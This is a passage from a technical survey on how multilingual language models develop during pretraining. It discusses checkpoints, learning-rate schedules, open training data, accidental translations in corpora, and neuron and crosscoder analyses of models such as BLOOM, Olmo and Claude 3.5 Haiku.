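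The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later filled such a gap in the published checkpoints of its Olmo 2 1B model. The first checkpoint was the untrained weights, and the next came after 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. Ai2 then started again from the same untrained weights, trained for 37,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, according to *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. The new run added nine checkpoints from before the 21-billion-token mark.

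However, the new checkpoints do not exactly match the finished model's training history. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of updates. Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly and notes that both sets include checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. A careful user would run the planned analysis on both copies of these three checkpoints before combining the sets into one timeline.

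Extra checkpoints help only if the test can detect the changes between them. Suppose a model translates 30 of 100 test words correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a two-point rise from one checkpoint to the next could easily be noise. Testing both checkpoints on the same words reduces the noise, as does using more words. Some tests show no progress early in training. In *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on eight datasets. After 300 billion tokens, nearly all of the largest models still scored close to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, while easier tests showed clear differences between the datasets.

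With too few checkpoints, a gradual rise can look like a sudden one. This is one reason to be cautious about an apparent jump in sharing between languages in BLOOM, whose smaller models have only four to eight usable checkpoints.

### The learning rate changes the model too

The learning rate *η* sets how far each update moves the weights *w*. The update is *w* ← *w* − *ηd*, where *d* is the direction computed from a batch. Many recent models train with a short warm-up, in which the rate rises, a long stable phase at a constant rate, and a cooldown, in which the rate falls. At a high constant rate, the weights keep overshooting because each batch moves them in a slightly different direction. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the model predicts better.

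In Nezhurina and colleagues' runs of 300 billion tokens, the average score on 11 tests began to rise faster at 240 billion, when the cooldown started. The team used the same dataset throughout each run, so new training material can't explain the change. Someone who compared a checkpoint at 230 billion tokens with the finished model might credit the improvement to the extra 70 billion tokens of training, when much of it came from the lower learning rate.

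A cooldown checkpoint differs from a stable-phase checkpoint in two ways: it has been trained on more text, and some of that training used a lower learning rate. This complicates comparisons between the two checkpoints that OpenEuroLLM links most prominently, which come from before and after Prelude's cooldown. If French and German representations are more alike in the later checkpoint, the cause could be the additional text, the lower learning rate or a change in the data. OpenEuroLLM has not yet published the data for the cooldown.

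Comparisons should stay within one phase, preferably the stable one. In the cooldown, the learning rate changes at every step, so two checkpoints differ in both learning rate and amount of training. Under Prelude's schedule, the first of the 496 checkpoints falls in the 4,000-iteration warm-up, the next 396 in the stable phase, and the last 99 in the cooldown. The nine-language model produced its first translations well inside its stable phase, so a change in learning rate did not trigger them.

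Developers divide training into phases differently. *EuroLLM-22B* describes a learning rate that warms up, stays constant up to 3.6 trillion tokens, falls to a tenth of its peak over the next 400 billion, and drops to zero in a last phase. Tilde also ended TildeOpen's training with a cooldown, which overlapped with the final period of equal language shares. If the company released checkpoints, only those from before the cooldown would show the effect of returning to equal shares separately from the effect of the cooldown.

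Many older models have no phase with a constant learning rate because their developers used a cosine schedule. This schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve for most of the run, so any two checkpoints after the warm-up differ in learning rate. Developers apparently lose little performance by using a constant rate instead. Nezhurina's team tuned both schedules for runs of 50 billion tokens and got matching test scores.

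A constant learning rate also allows a more direct remedy. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that a researcher can take a checkpoint from any point in the stable phase and cool it down. Cooling down several such checkpoints, with the same data and cooldown length, produces models that differ mainly in how much data they were trained on beforehand.

The compute needed for a cooldown depends heavily on the size of the training run. Nezhurina's team used 827 A100 hours to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and the cooldown took a fifth of that, or about 165 hours. Cooling down Prelude's checkpoint at 1.05 trillion tokens in the same proportion would take another 260 billion tokens. An extrapolation from the team's largest runs puts this at roughly 27,000 A100 hours for a single checkpoint.

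### Data order, language counts and the tokenizer

If the weights at each checkpoint are published with the order of the training data, researchers can look up the text the model was trained on between two checkpoints. They can check whether a sudden improvement in Finnish, for example, followed a batch of Finnish textbooks, and then repeat that part of the training without the textbooks. A list of datasets is not enough for this, because it does not show when each text was used.

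The nine-language model's training mixture is well documented. The training program drew each sequence at random, with a 50% chance of English and a 6.25% chance of each of the other eight languages, and never used a text twice. The mixture therefore stayed the same throughout training, so no planned change in it could explain why the model began to translate. The team published the code and the checkpoints.

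For Prelude, OpenEuroLLM has released the program that packed the data into training sequences, so outsiders should in principle be able to rebuild the data order for the stable phase. OpenEuroLLM also publishes the number of tokens in each language, which researchers need because the average used above hides large differences between languages. A language with a tenth of the average share would reach 690 million tokens only after more than a trillion tokens of training.

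The amount of text a token covers varies by tokenizer and language, which is one reason to publish the tokenizer with the model. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), OpenEuroLLM tested two of its own tokenizers on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages. The larger, with 262,144 entries (the size of Prelude's vocabulary), used 2.12 tokens per word on average, and the smaller used 2.31. At these rates, 20.1 billion tokens would be about 9.5 billion words with the larger tokenizer and 8.7 billion with the smaller. Two languages can differ much more than this under the same tokenizer.

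OpenEuroLLM (2025) trained each of its 38 single-language models on 100 billion tokens with a common tokenizer and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. These models provide a baseline for multilingual ones. For example, researchers can test whether a multilingual model learns French verb agreement from less French text than the French-only model needed. But the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text in different languages, so researchers should convert token counts to words or characters before ranking languages by how fast the models learned them.

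In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), who were not the model's developers, retrained the English-centred Olmo 3 7B from scratch using its published data and code. They used Google's own chips and different software, and matched the original's loss curve and its results on held-out measures. Two models with equal scores may still work differently inside, so a checkpoint from such a rerun is evidence about the training recipe rather than about the original model.

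### Optimizer states

To continue training from a checkpoint exactly as the developers would have, a researcher needs more than the weights. Prelude and the nine-language model both used optimizers of the Adam type, which keep two running averages for every weight. One follows the gradient *g*, the direction and size of the change that the latest batch calls for, and the other follows its square:

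*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

Each weight then moves in proportion to *m*ₜ/√*v*ₜ, apart from small corrections. The averages *m*ₜ and *v*ₜ make up most of the optimizer state. If that state is missing, they start again from zero, and the first updates after the restart differ from those the original run would have made.

How long the disturbance lasts depends on β₂. Prelude used β₂ = 0.95, so its average mostly reflects the last 20 updates and recovers almost at once. The nine-language model used 0.999, which extends that window to about 1,000 updates, or two checkpoint intervals.

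Optimizer states matter most when a researcher wants to resume training with one thing changed, for example by removing German from the data after 2 trillion tokens to see whether the representations it shares with Dutch degrade. Without the states, it is best to restart two copies from the same weights, one with German and one without. The missing states disturb both copies in the same way, so the difference between them still shows the effect of removing German.

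One reason to leave out the optimizer states is their size. Training programs commonly store the optimizer's two averages and a full-precision copy of the weights at four bytes per number. For Prelude, these would take up about 109 gigabytes per checkpoint, six times the size of the published file, and about 54 terabytes for all 496 checkpoints. The branches that OpenEuroLLM describes contain the weights, configuration, tokenizer and sample texts, but no optimizer states.

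In November 2026, Ai2 released five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which its *Introducing Olmicro* presents as a way to study how language models learn using modest computing resources. *Olmicro* (2026) reports that the release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and training states, including the optimizer's, along with the data, code and logs. This shows that a developer can publish all of these together, at least for small models. All five models follow the same recipe, so researchers can also compare sizes.

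### Repeated runs

A number called the seed fixes a model's random starting weights and usually the order of its training data, so a different seed gives a different model. With another seed, the nine-language model might have begun to translate after 9 billion tokens or after 14 billion. A single run can't show how much that point varies between seeds, however closely spaced its checkpoints are.

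With several runs, researchers can report when an event happens on average during training and how much that timing varies. They can also change the starting weights and the data order separately to see which matters more. For English, the PolyPythias models repeat the training of Pythia, an earlier research suite, with different seeds. The two versions of Olmo 2 1B's early training are a much weaker substitute because they started from the same weights, so their differences probably understate the effect of a new seed.

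BLOOM, SmolLM3, Apertus, Prelude and the nine-language model each provide one training run per size. Many universities could afford to repeat the nine-language run, which took eight A100 processors less than 12 days. Its 200 checkpoints fit in about 670 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. For the large models, the lack of repeat runs also limits comparisons between sizes. If the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model develops some shared representation earlier than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, the cause may be the size or the random seed, and more checkpoints from the same two runs would not show which.

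## What can be learned from open training data that closed models do not allow?

Checkpoints show when a model changed, but not which text changed it. If the developers also publish the training data, researchers can count how often a word, a fact or a translation appears there and compare the count with what the model does. The table lists five levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it and lets researchers answer a new kind of question.

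| Level of access | A question it first makes answerable |
|---|---|
| Text interface only | Does the model answer a question correctly in both Korean and English? |
| Final weights | Do the two languages use the same internal features? |
| Weights with data | Does the model translate a word better if the word appeared near its translation in the training text? |
| Checkpoints with data | How early in training does a fact's frequency in the data start to predict whether the model recalls it? |
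| Means to retrain | Would the model still translate if its training data contained no translations? |

A company's staff can have all five levels of access to a model that outsiders can use only through a text interface. Some of the best evidence on shared representations therefore comes from models that only their developers can examine.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case is Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which found features shared across languages when the model was asked for the opposite of "small". The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features stand in for the original model's neurons, and used it to diagram which features influenced the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in the English,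 French and Chinese versions of the prompt, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in all three simplified diagrams.

The team then tested the diagrams on Claude. They replaced the antonym features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the intervention pushed the model well outside its usual range. But the strength needed was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share the mechanism.

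To look beyond single prompts, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system.

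The interventions are good evidence that a commercial model uses some of the same components for several languages. It is less clear how much of the model's processing depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also does not explain how attention moves information between positions in the text.

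Outsiders cannot repeat the study without the model's weights, which Anthropic has not released. They can no longer prompt it on Anthropic's own platforms either, since requests to retired models fail and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 19 February 2026. The company has committed to preserving the weights and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies when a model is retired.

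Anthropic has released circuit-tracing tools for open-weight models and used them to study multilingual representations in two small ones, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits in models they had trained on data that was 20% to 90% English. They found circuits shared across languages in the middle layers, but those for determiners and prepositions stayed largely specific to one language. Such studies can show that other models have similar features, but they cannot confirm the result for Claude.

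Outsiders cannot find out when the features Claude shares across languages formed, because they don't have its training checkpoints. A smaller finished model cannot replace those checkpoints, since it is not an early stage of the larger one. Without the training data, outsiders also cannot check whether the features developed from translated text or from separate texts in each language.

### Accidental multilingual text

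A model trained on "English" text that can handle German may have generalised from English, or it may have learned from unnoticed German text in its training data. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) looked for non-English text in six corpora that developers commonly treat as English. They ran a language classifier on every line and kept the lines it classified as non-English with a confidence above 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they used only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total.

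All six corpora contained other languages, in amounts from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. These were tiny percentages of the training data, such as 0.78% for RoBERTa, an encoder model, and 0.22% for T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The classifier also mislabeled some English text as another language. The researchers read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus, and 55 of those from a collection of stories were English, many of them snippets of dialogue.

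Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested how well several models identified parts of speech in other languages. For the larger RoBERTa, the amount of training text in a language predicted accuracy better (rank correlation 0.67) than the language's grammatical distance from English did (−0.30). For T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13. They attribute this to T5's tokenizer, which replaced many characters from other scripts with a placeholder, so the model could learn little from that text. None of the models was decoder-only, but the contents of the corpora matter for research on decoder-only models too, because a model trained on "only English" has probably been trained on millions of tokens of other languages.

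Accidental translations are rarer, and they bear more directly on whether a model can learn to connect languages without translated examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for them in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used a program to tag the language of each token in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and found that 1.4% of the passages contained both English and one of 44 other languages. They then used a separate multilingual model to convert the sentences in these passages to vectors, and paired sentences in different languages whose vectors were close.

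In PaLM's training data, 0.34% of all passages contained at least one translated pair. These passages held more than 30 million pairs, with thousands or more for each of the 44 languages studied. PaLM was therefore trained on translations in every one of these languages, although its developers had not deliberately added any. Most mixed-language passages contained no translations. In a hand-checked sample of 100 English–French passages, 20 contained translations and another 20 had related content in both languages. The rest were mostly references, conversations that switched language, and unrelated text from the same web page.

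Reading the data also led to a better way of prompting the model. Researchers usually ask for a French translation by writing the label "French:", but many translations in PaLM's data were labeled with the language's own name, "Français:". When Briakou's team used such labels without giving examples, PaLM's average score for translating out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. The score rose mostly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the labels made no difference. Anyone with a text interface could have tried these labels, but earlier tests with the usual label had made PaLM look much worse at translation than it was.

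Google has not published this corpus. Briakou listed a University of Maryland address, and her two co-authors listed Google addresses. Researchers without a connection to Google cannot count the pairs again or check how well the language tagger performed on a language such as Lao.

An open corpus lets anyone compare a model's translations of individual words with how those words appear in its training data. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 167 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public corpus. Their sample was 82% English, 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. They checked whether each Chinese or Indonesian test word ever appeared within 2,048 tokens of its English translation. The model was more likely to translate a word correctly if it had.

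Common words are easier to learn and more likely to appear near a translation, so Qorib and colleagues grouped the words by frequency before comparing them. But the model translated very poorly overall. From Chinese to English it scored about 1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences an output shares with a human translation. The result is therefore about translating single words correctly.

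With checkpoints as well as training data, researchers can test whether accidental translations in the data explain when a model changes. Körner and colleagues searched the data of their nine-language model for translated sentences at 51 of its 200 checkpoints. The average rate ranged from 0.24% for the Chinese and Indonesian pair to 1.61% for English and Spanish, and it did not rise or fall significantly during training for any pair. A general increase in accidental translations therefore cannot explain why the model began to translate when it did. The search would have missed a short burst between the sampled checkpoints.

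### Tracing facts through Olmo's checkpoints

A model may answer a question in Catalan because it was trained on the fact in Catalan, or because it learned the fact in English and can use it in both languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), using an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and its training corpus, Dolma. They tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, when the model had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

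At each checkpoint, the researchers tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as France to Paris, through one of 12 relations, such as "capital of". The prompt contained three solved examples and then the question, and an answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in it. Some earlier studies had checked only the first token, which can't distinguish "Antwerp" from "Antananarivo" because both begin with the token "Ant".

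To estimate a fact's frequency in each language, the team counted the Dolma documents that contain both its subject and its object in that language. This works well for Chinese, since 法国 and 巴黎 (France and Paris) rarely appear together in other languages. But "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so both languages get the same count. The researchers repeated the analysis without such facts and found the same trends. At every checkpoint, they used counts from the whole corpus, including text the model had not yet been trained on.

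English recall rose to about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly improved after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much lower, typically before step 2,000, while French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. Script seemed to matter more than language family. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving, while Greek, which is distantly related to English but has its own alphabet, stopped early.

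Across all 12 languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recall at step 400,000. The correlation was weak at step 10,000 but reached 0.95 by step 30,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that frequency is the main driver of recall in every language. However, each fact is either recalled or not, so the probability of recall is an average over many facts and hides the exceptions. The pooled correlation also partly reflects differences between languages, because English facts are both more frequent and better recalled than Arabic ones.

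The researchers also tested how well frequency predicts whether the model recalls an individual fact. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that worked best and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it and none below it. The predictions were right for 60% to 84% of facts, which Liu and colleagues call much better than random guessing. A stricter comparison is to always guess the more common outcome. The table shows this comparison for six languages, using the team's counts and excluding facts whose names are identical in several languages.

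| Language | Facts tested | Threshold (documents) | Recalled, at or above threshold | Recalled, below threshold | Right predictions from frequency | Right predictions from always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 108 | 740 | 7 | 751 | 747 |
| Spanish | 933 | 5 | 391 | 106 | 546 | 497 |
| French | 943 | 19 | 436 | 134 | 588 | 570 |
| Russian | 1,084 | 201 | 17 | 319 | 761 | 748 |
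| Chinese | 1,192 | 502 | 17 | 296 | 889 | 879 |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 3,485 | 1 | 209 | 988 | 987 |

In Arabic the model fails on most facts, so predicting failure every time gets only one fewer fact right than predicting from frequency. Frequency improves predictions most in Spanish, by about five percentage points, and the gain is under two points in each of the other 11 languages. The model is more likely to recall frequent facts in every language, but a single frequency threshold does little to predict which facts it will get right.

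Liu and colleagues attribute most of the recalled facts below the frequency threshold to transfer from English. By that account, transfer would explain 209 of the 210 facts the model recalls in Arabic. But the Arabic threshold is so high that a fact found in 3,000 documents would count as rare, while in Spanish five documents are enough for a fact to count as frequent. The split therefore doesn't reliably measure how much recall comes from transfer.

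Many of the facts below the threshold concern continents or religions. Liu and colleagues suggest that names transfer easily between languages. These relations also have few possible answers, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses, helped by the solved examples in the prompt. In Arabic, the model recalled almost no birthplaces, which are much harder to guess.

They also compared the model's internal vectors for each question with those for its English version. For low-frequency facts, the vectors were more similar when the model recalled the fact than when it didn't, which is consistent with transfer from English. But the checkpoints show that this difference became clear only after about step 50,000. By step 20,000, the model could already recall more than 60% of the low-frequency facts that Liu's team attributes to transfer in Arabic, Greek and Korean. If similarity to English had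 made recall possible, the difference should have appeared before the model could recall those facts.

The finding that transfer is limited is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The model recalled about 82% of the English facts in the table and 18% of the Arabic ones, so it could not recall in Arabic most of what it recalled in English.

### From correlation to cause

Facts that appear often in a corpus tend to differ from rare ones in other ways too, such as concerning well-known places and appearing in many languages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what causes recall would require training on a deliberately altered corpus. Blevins and Zettlemoyer likewise name retraining on verified English as the obvious next step, but they doubt that anyone could remove every trace of other languages from so much text.

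Briakou's team tested the effect of accidental translations in training data by training smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained them, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. Without these passages, a 1-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt, fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The translations clearly helped the small model, but the full PaLM, nearly 70 times the size of the larger test model, may not have depended on them as much.

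In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on open web data. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English paired with French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. When they put back only the documents containing translations, about a seventh of what they had removed, the score recovered to 20.2. Putting back documents that mixed the languages but contained no translations instead raised it only to 12.4.

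Part of the drop came from models that failed to switch languages. When asked for German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the original, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. It also matched words to their translations less reliably. Halfway through its layers, a word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation 55% of the time, compared with 69% in the original model. For whole sentences, the figure fell only from 94% to 93%. So a model can learn similar representations for sentences with the same meaning even when almost no training document contains both languages.

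Shao and colleagues also report that understanding and reasoning barely declined, but some of those tests could hardly have shown a loss. On a yes-or-no test of whether two German sentences are paraphrases, the models scored 52% both with and without mixed documents, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The translation result is much more informative, though it covers only small models and languages written in the Latin alphabet. The 12 models together took about 74,000 hours of A100 processor time, so many university groups could not run such an experiment even when the data is free.

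Repeating an analysis also requires the same text, and a published corpus can change or disappear. Liu's counts apply to version 1.7 of Dolma. If a host deletes documents after a copyright complaint, someone who repeats the count may get a different answer and have no way to tell whether the first team made a mistake. Developers can publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file, so that researchers can detect changes to the text. But researchers need a complete archived copy to recover what the model was trained on.

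## When do neurons and features come to serve several languages?

To see whether several languages came to use the same components, researchers have to look inside a model's checkpoints. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied individual neurons in the checkpoints of BLOOM-560M and repeated the main tests on BLOOM-7.1B. They also trained a 257-million-parameter model on equal shares of 16 European and African languages, saving it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072, as well as every 5,000 steps. Training took three days on one A100 processor.

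### Neurons tied to a concept

Each layer of a decoder model contains a block of neurons that processes every token position separately, and each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 of these neurons, and Riemenschneider and Frank wanted to know which ones respond to a given concept, such as an earthquake, in each language.

They took 200 word senses from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each sense they gathered between 100 and 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them all into the other languages. They then ranked the sentences by a neuron's highest activation in each. A neuron that detects earthquakes should put the earthquake sentences at the top. Average precision measures how well it does so:

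AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Pₙ is the share of the first n sentences that contain the concept, and Rₙ is the share of all sentences containing the concept that are among those n. A perfect detector scores 1. The 500 highest-scoring neurons are the concept's "experts" in that language, and the overlap between two languages is the fraction of the 500 that appears in both lists.

In the later checkpoints, two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 experts, or some 83 neurons, while two random sets of that size would share only two or three. But some neurons may respond to many concepts, which would also produce overlap. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), which looks at neurons tied to facts, allows for this by subtracting the overlap between neurons for different facts.

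Sharing was weak at step 1,000, was clearly stronger by step 100,000 and barely changed after that. Step 100,000 comes after about 55 billion tokens, a sixth of the run. Riemenschneider and Frank describe the change as gradual, but only one BLOOM-560M checkpoint lies between steps 1,000 and 100,000, so the BLOOM files can't show how fast it happened.

Their own model shows the start of training in more detail. By step 512, its expert neurons separated languages in Cyrillic script from those in Latin script, and related languages had begun to share experts. Germanic and Romance languages had more in common with each other than with the Bantu languages, though all three groups use the Latin alphabet. Shared spelling can't explain all of the overlap, because in BLOOM the Dravidian languages Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu were closely aligned although each has its own script.

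The distribution of experts across layers also changed during training. In untrained BLOOM-560M, the first layer held the most experts, because an untrained neuron can respond only to particular tokens. This concentration in the first layer was even stronger at step 1,000. Overlap between languages later grew mainly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The early layers still held many experts, but the languages shared few of them.

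Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a probe to identify the language from the internal vector of one random token. At step 1,000, the probe did well at every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. Information about the language had become harder to extract in the layers where the concept neurons overlapped.

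### What happens when researchers switch the neurons on

Two languages can activate the same neuron without the model using it in the same way, so Riemenschneider and Frank also intervened on the neurons directly. For each of 200 concepts, they took the 500 expert neurons identified from Spanish text and fixed each one at its median activation for that concept. They then had BLOOM-560M generate 100 texts per concept from an empty prompt and used a detection program to identify the language of each text.

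At step 1,000 the model wrote mostly punctuation. At step 10,000 it wrote mainly Spanish, with a good deal of English and some Portuguese and Chinese. By step 100,000 it wrote more English than Spanish, and at step 400,000 the Spanish earthquake neurons led it to write an English passage about strong earthquakes in Japan. Neurons found in Chinese text showed the same shift. Neurons found in Swahili text rarely produced Swahili at any checkpoint.

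Late in training, neurons found in Spanish text could steer the topic without steering the language. The switch to English is harder to interpret because English is the largest language in BLOOM's data, so the model may write English by default from an empty prompt, and Riemenschneider and Frank report no run without steering. They also counted only the output languages and judged the topics from examples. Some examples are weak, such as the garbled English passage about risks to a city that came from steering with the earthquake neurons found in Chinese text. It would help to steer with only the one-sixth of the Spanish neurons that are shared with English, and then with only the rest.

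The Spanish stage also depends on the file labeled step 10,000, which duplicates the one labeled step 500,000. The step 10,000 label seems correct, because a file from step 500,000 should behave much like the one from step 400,000, and this one behaved quite differently.

### Compression, and two earlier studies of BLOOM

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the change as compression. In their account, the model first stores separate representations for "house", "casa" and "Haus", then replaces them with a single one because its capacity is limited. As further evidence, they calculated mutual information, which measures how well the expert scores in one language predict those in another, and found that it rose along with the overlap.

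Compression would increase sharing between languages, but an increase doesn't show that limited capacity caused it. A neuron that serves several languages also receives useful updates from all of them, which could favour sharing even in a model with spare capacity. Comparing models of different sizes tests the explanation more directly, because if limited capacity causes sharing, smaller models should share more.

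Two earlier studies compared BLOOM models of different sizes and got opposite results. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti) found the most overlap in the smallest of three models for most of training. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that alignment increased with size across five models, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

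The studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that encode grammar, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and by "neuron" they mean one of the numbers in the vector that passes between layers. For each grammatical category and language, they trained a probe on varying subsets of these numbers and picked the 50 most informative. Two random sets of 50 would overlap by about 5% in BLOOM-560M, whose vector has 1,024 numbers, but by only 2.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose vector has 2,048. Chance therefore adds more to the measured overlap in the smallest model than in larger ones.

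Wang's team then tested whether overlap correlates with cross-lingual transfer. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples and tested it in other languages on natural language inference and part-of-speech tagging. Averaged over languages, overlap and transfer correlated at 0.81 for inference and 0.94 for tagging in the 560M model, and at 0.80 and 0.83 in the 1.1B model.

But at one checkpoint in each of these two models (step 600,000 for the 560M model and step 400,000 for the 1.1B model), overlap almost disappeared, transfer fell to about chance, and performance in English also got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models can pass through bad configurations, but say the files may also have been saved incorrectly. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded the 560M checkpoint because its file appeared to be corrupted.

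With six or eight checkpoints, a single failure like this can produce a high correlation. The 1.7B model had no such failure, and its correlations across four checkpoints were only 0.40 and 0.26. They rose to 0.57 and 0.53 when the researchers counted each language at each checkpoint separately. The higher values could partly reflect lasting differences between languages, since a language close to English may both share more neurons with it and benefit more from English training throughout.

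Zeng and colleagues gave the models 100 Bible verses in each language, averaged each neuron's activation over each verse, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. Their alignment score is the average similarity between translations of the same verse minus the average similarity between different verses in different languages. Across BLOOM-7.1B's training checkpoints, the score rose, as did the model's accuracy at choosing the right English ending for a story in another language.

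They also found that neurons specific to one language became fewer during training and more concentrated in the first layers. In the finished model, the sets of such neurons for nine languages still made up about 42% of all neurons.

All three studies find the most sharing in the middle layers and, apart from the failed checkpoints, more sharing late in training than at the start. They leave compression unproven. Testing it properly would require training runs that differ only in model size, and a measure whose chance level doesn't depend on that size.

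### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Neurons are hard to study because many respond to several unrelated things. Learned sparse features, which Harrasse and colleagues used on finished models, are usually easier to name. But if researchers learn a separate set of features for each checkpoint, they don't know which features in one set correspond to features in the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one shared set for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied this method to pretraining.

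Suppose a researcher wants to compare three checkpoints of BLOOM-1.1B. They feed the same text to all three and record the vector xₖ that each checkpoint k produces in its middle layer. An encoder combines the three vectors into one list of 16,384 feature activations:

f = ReLU(Σₖ Eₖxₖ + b)

Eₖ is a matrix of learned weights for checkpoint k, b is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Next, a separate decoder for each checkpoint tries to rebuild that checkpoint's vector from the shared list:

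x̂ₖ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢₖ + bₖ

Here dᵢₖ is the direction that stands for feature i at checkpoint k. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

Loss = Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₖ‖

The first part is the error in rebuilding the vectors. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In the BLOOM crosscoder, about 118 of the 16,384 features were active on a typical token. Because all three checkpoints share one list of features, feature 12,140 is the same feature at each of them. If its direction vector is close to zero at the first checkpoint and long at the other two, the feature appeared between the first and second checkpoints. If the vector shrinks to zero later, the feature has vanished.

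A long direction shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it for the task of interest. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement. After "The farmer", for example, a model should prefer "is" to "are". Let m be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the researcher sets the feature to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. Their score, the relative indirect effect or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

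RelIEᵢₖ = |IEᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |IEᵢⱼ|

The sum runs over all the checkpoints j in the comparison. A feature with scores of 0, 0 and 1 matters only at the last of three checkpoints, and one with three equal scores matters equally at all of them. The scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how large a feature's effect is. Because they use absolute values, they also don't show whether the effect changes from helping to hurting.

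### From word endings to relative pronouns

Bayazit and colleagues compared BLOOM-1.1B with two English-centred models of similar size, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Pythia's accuracy on English agreement rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The table gives RelIE scores for some of the features they named.

| Model and feature | Early | Middle | Late |
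|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-1B (1, 4 and 286 billion tokens)** | | | |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| **BLOOM-1.1B (6, 55 and 341 billion tokens)** | | | |
| Main verbs, English only | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| "Boss", in five languages | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
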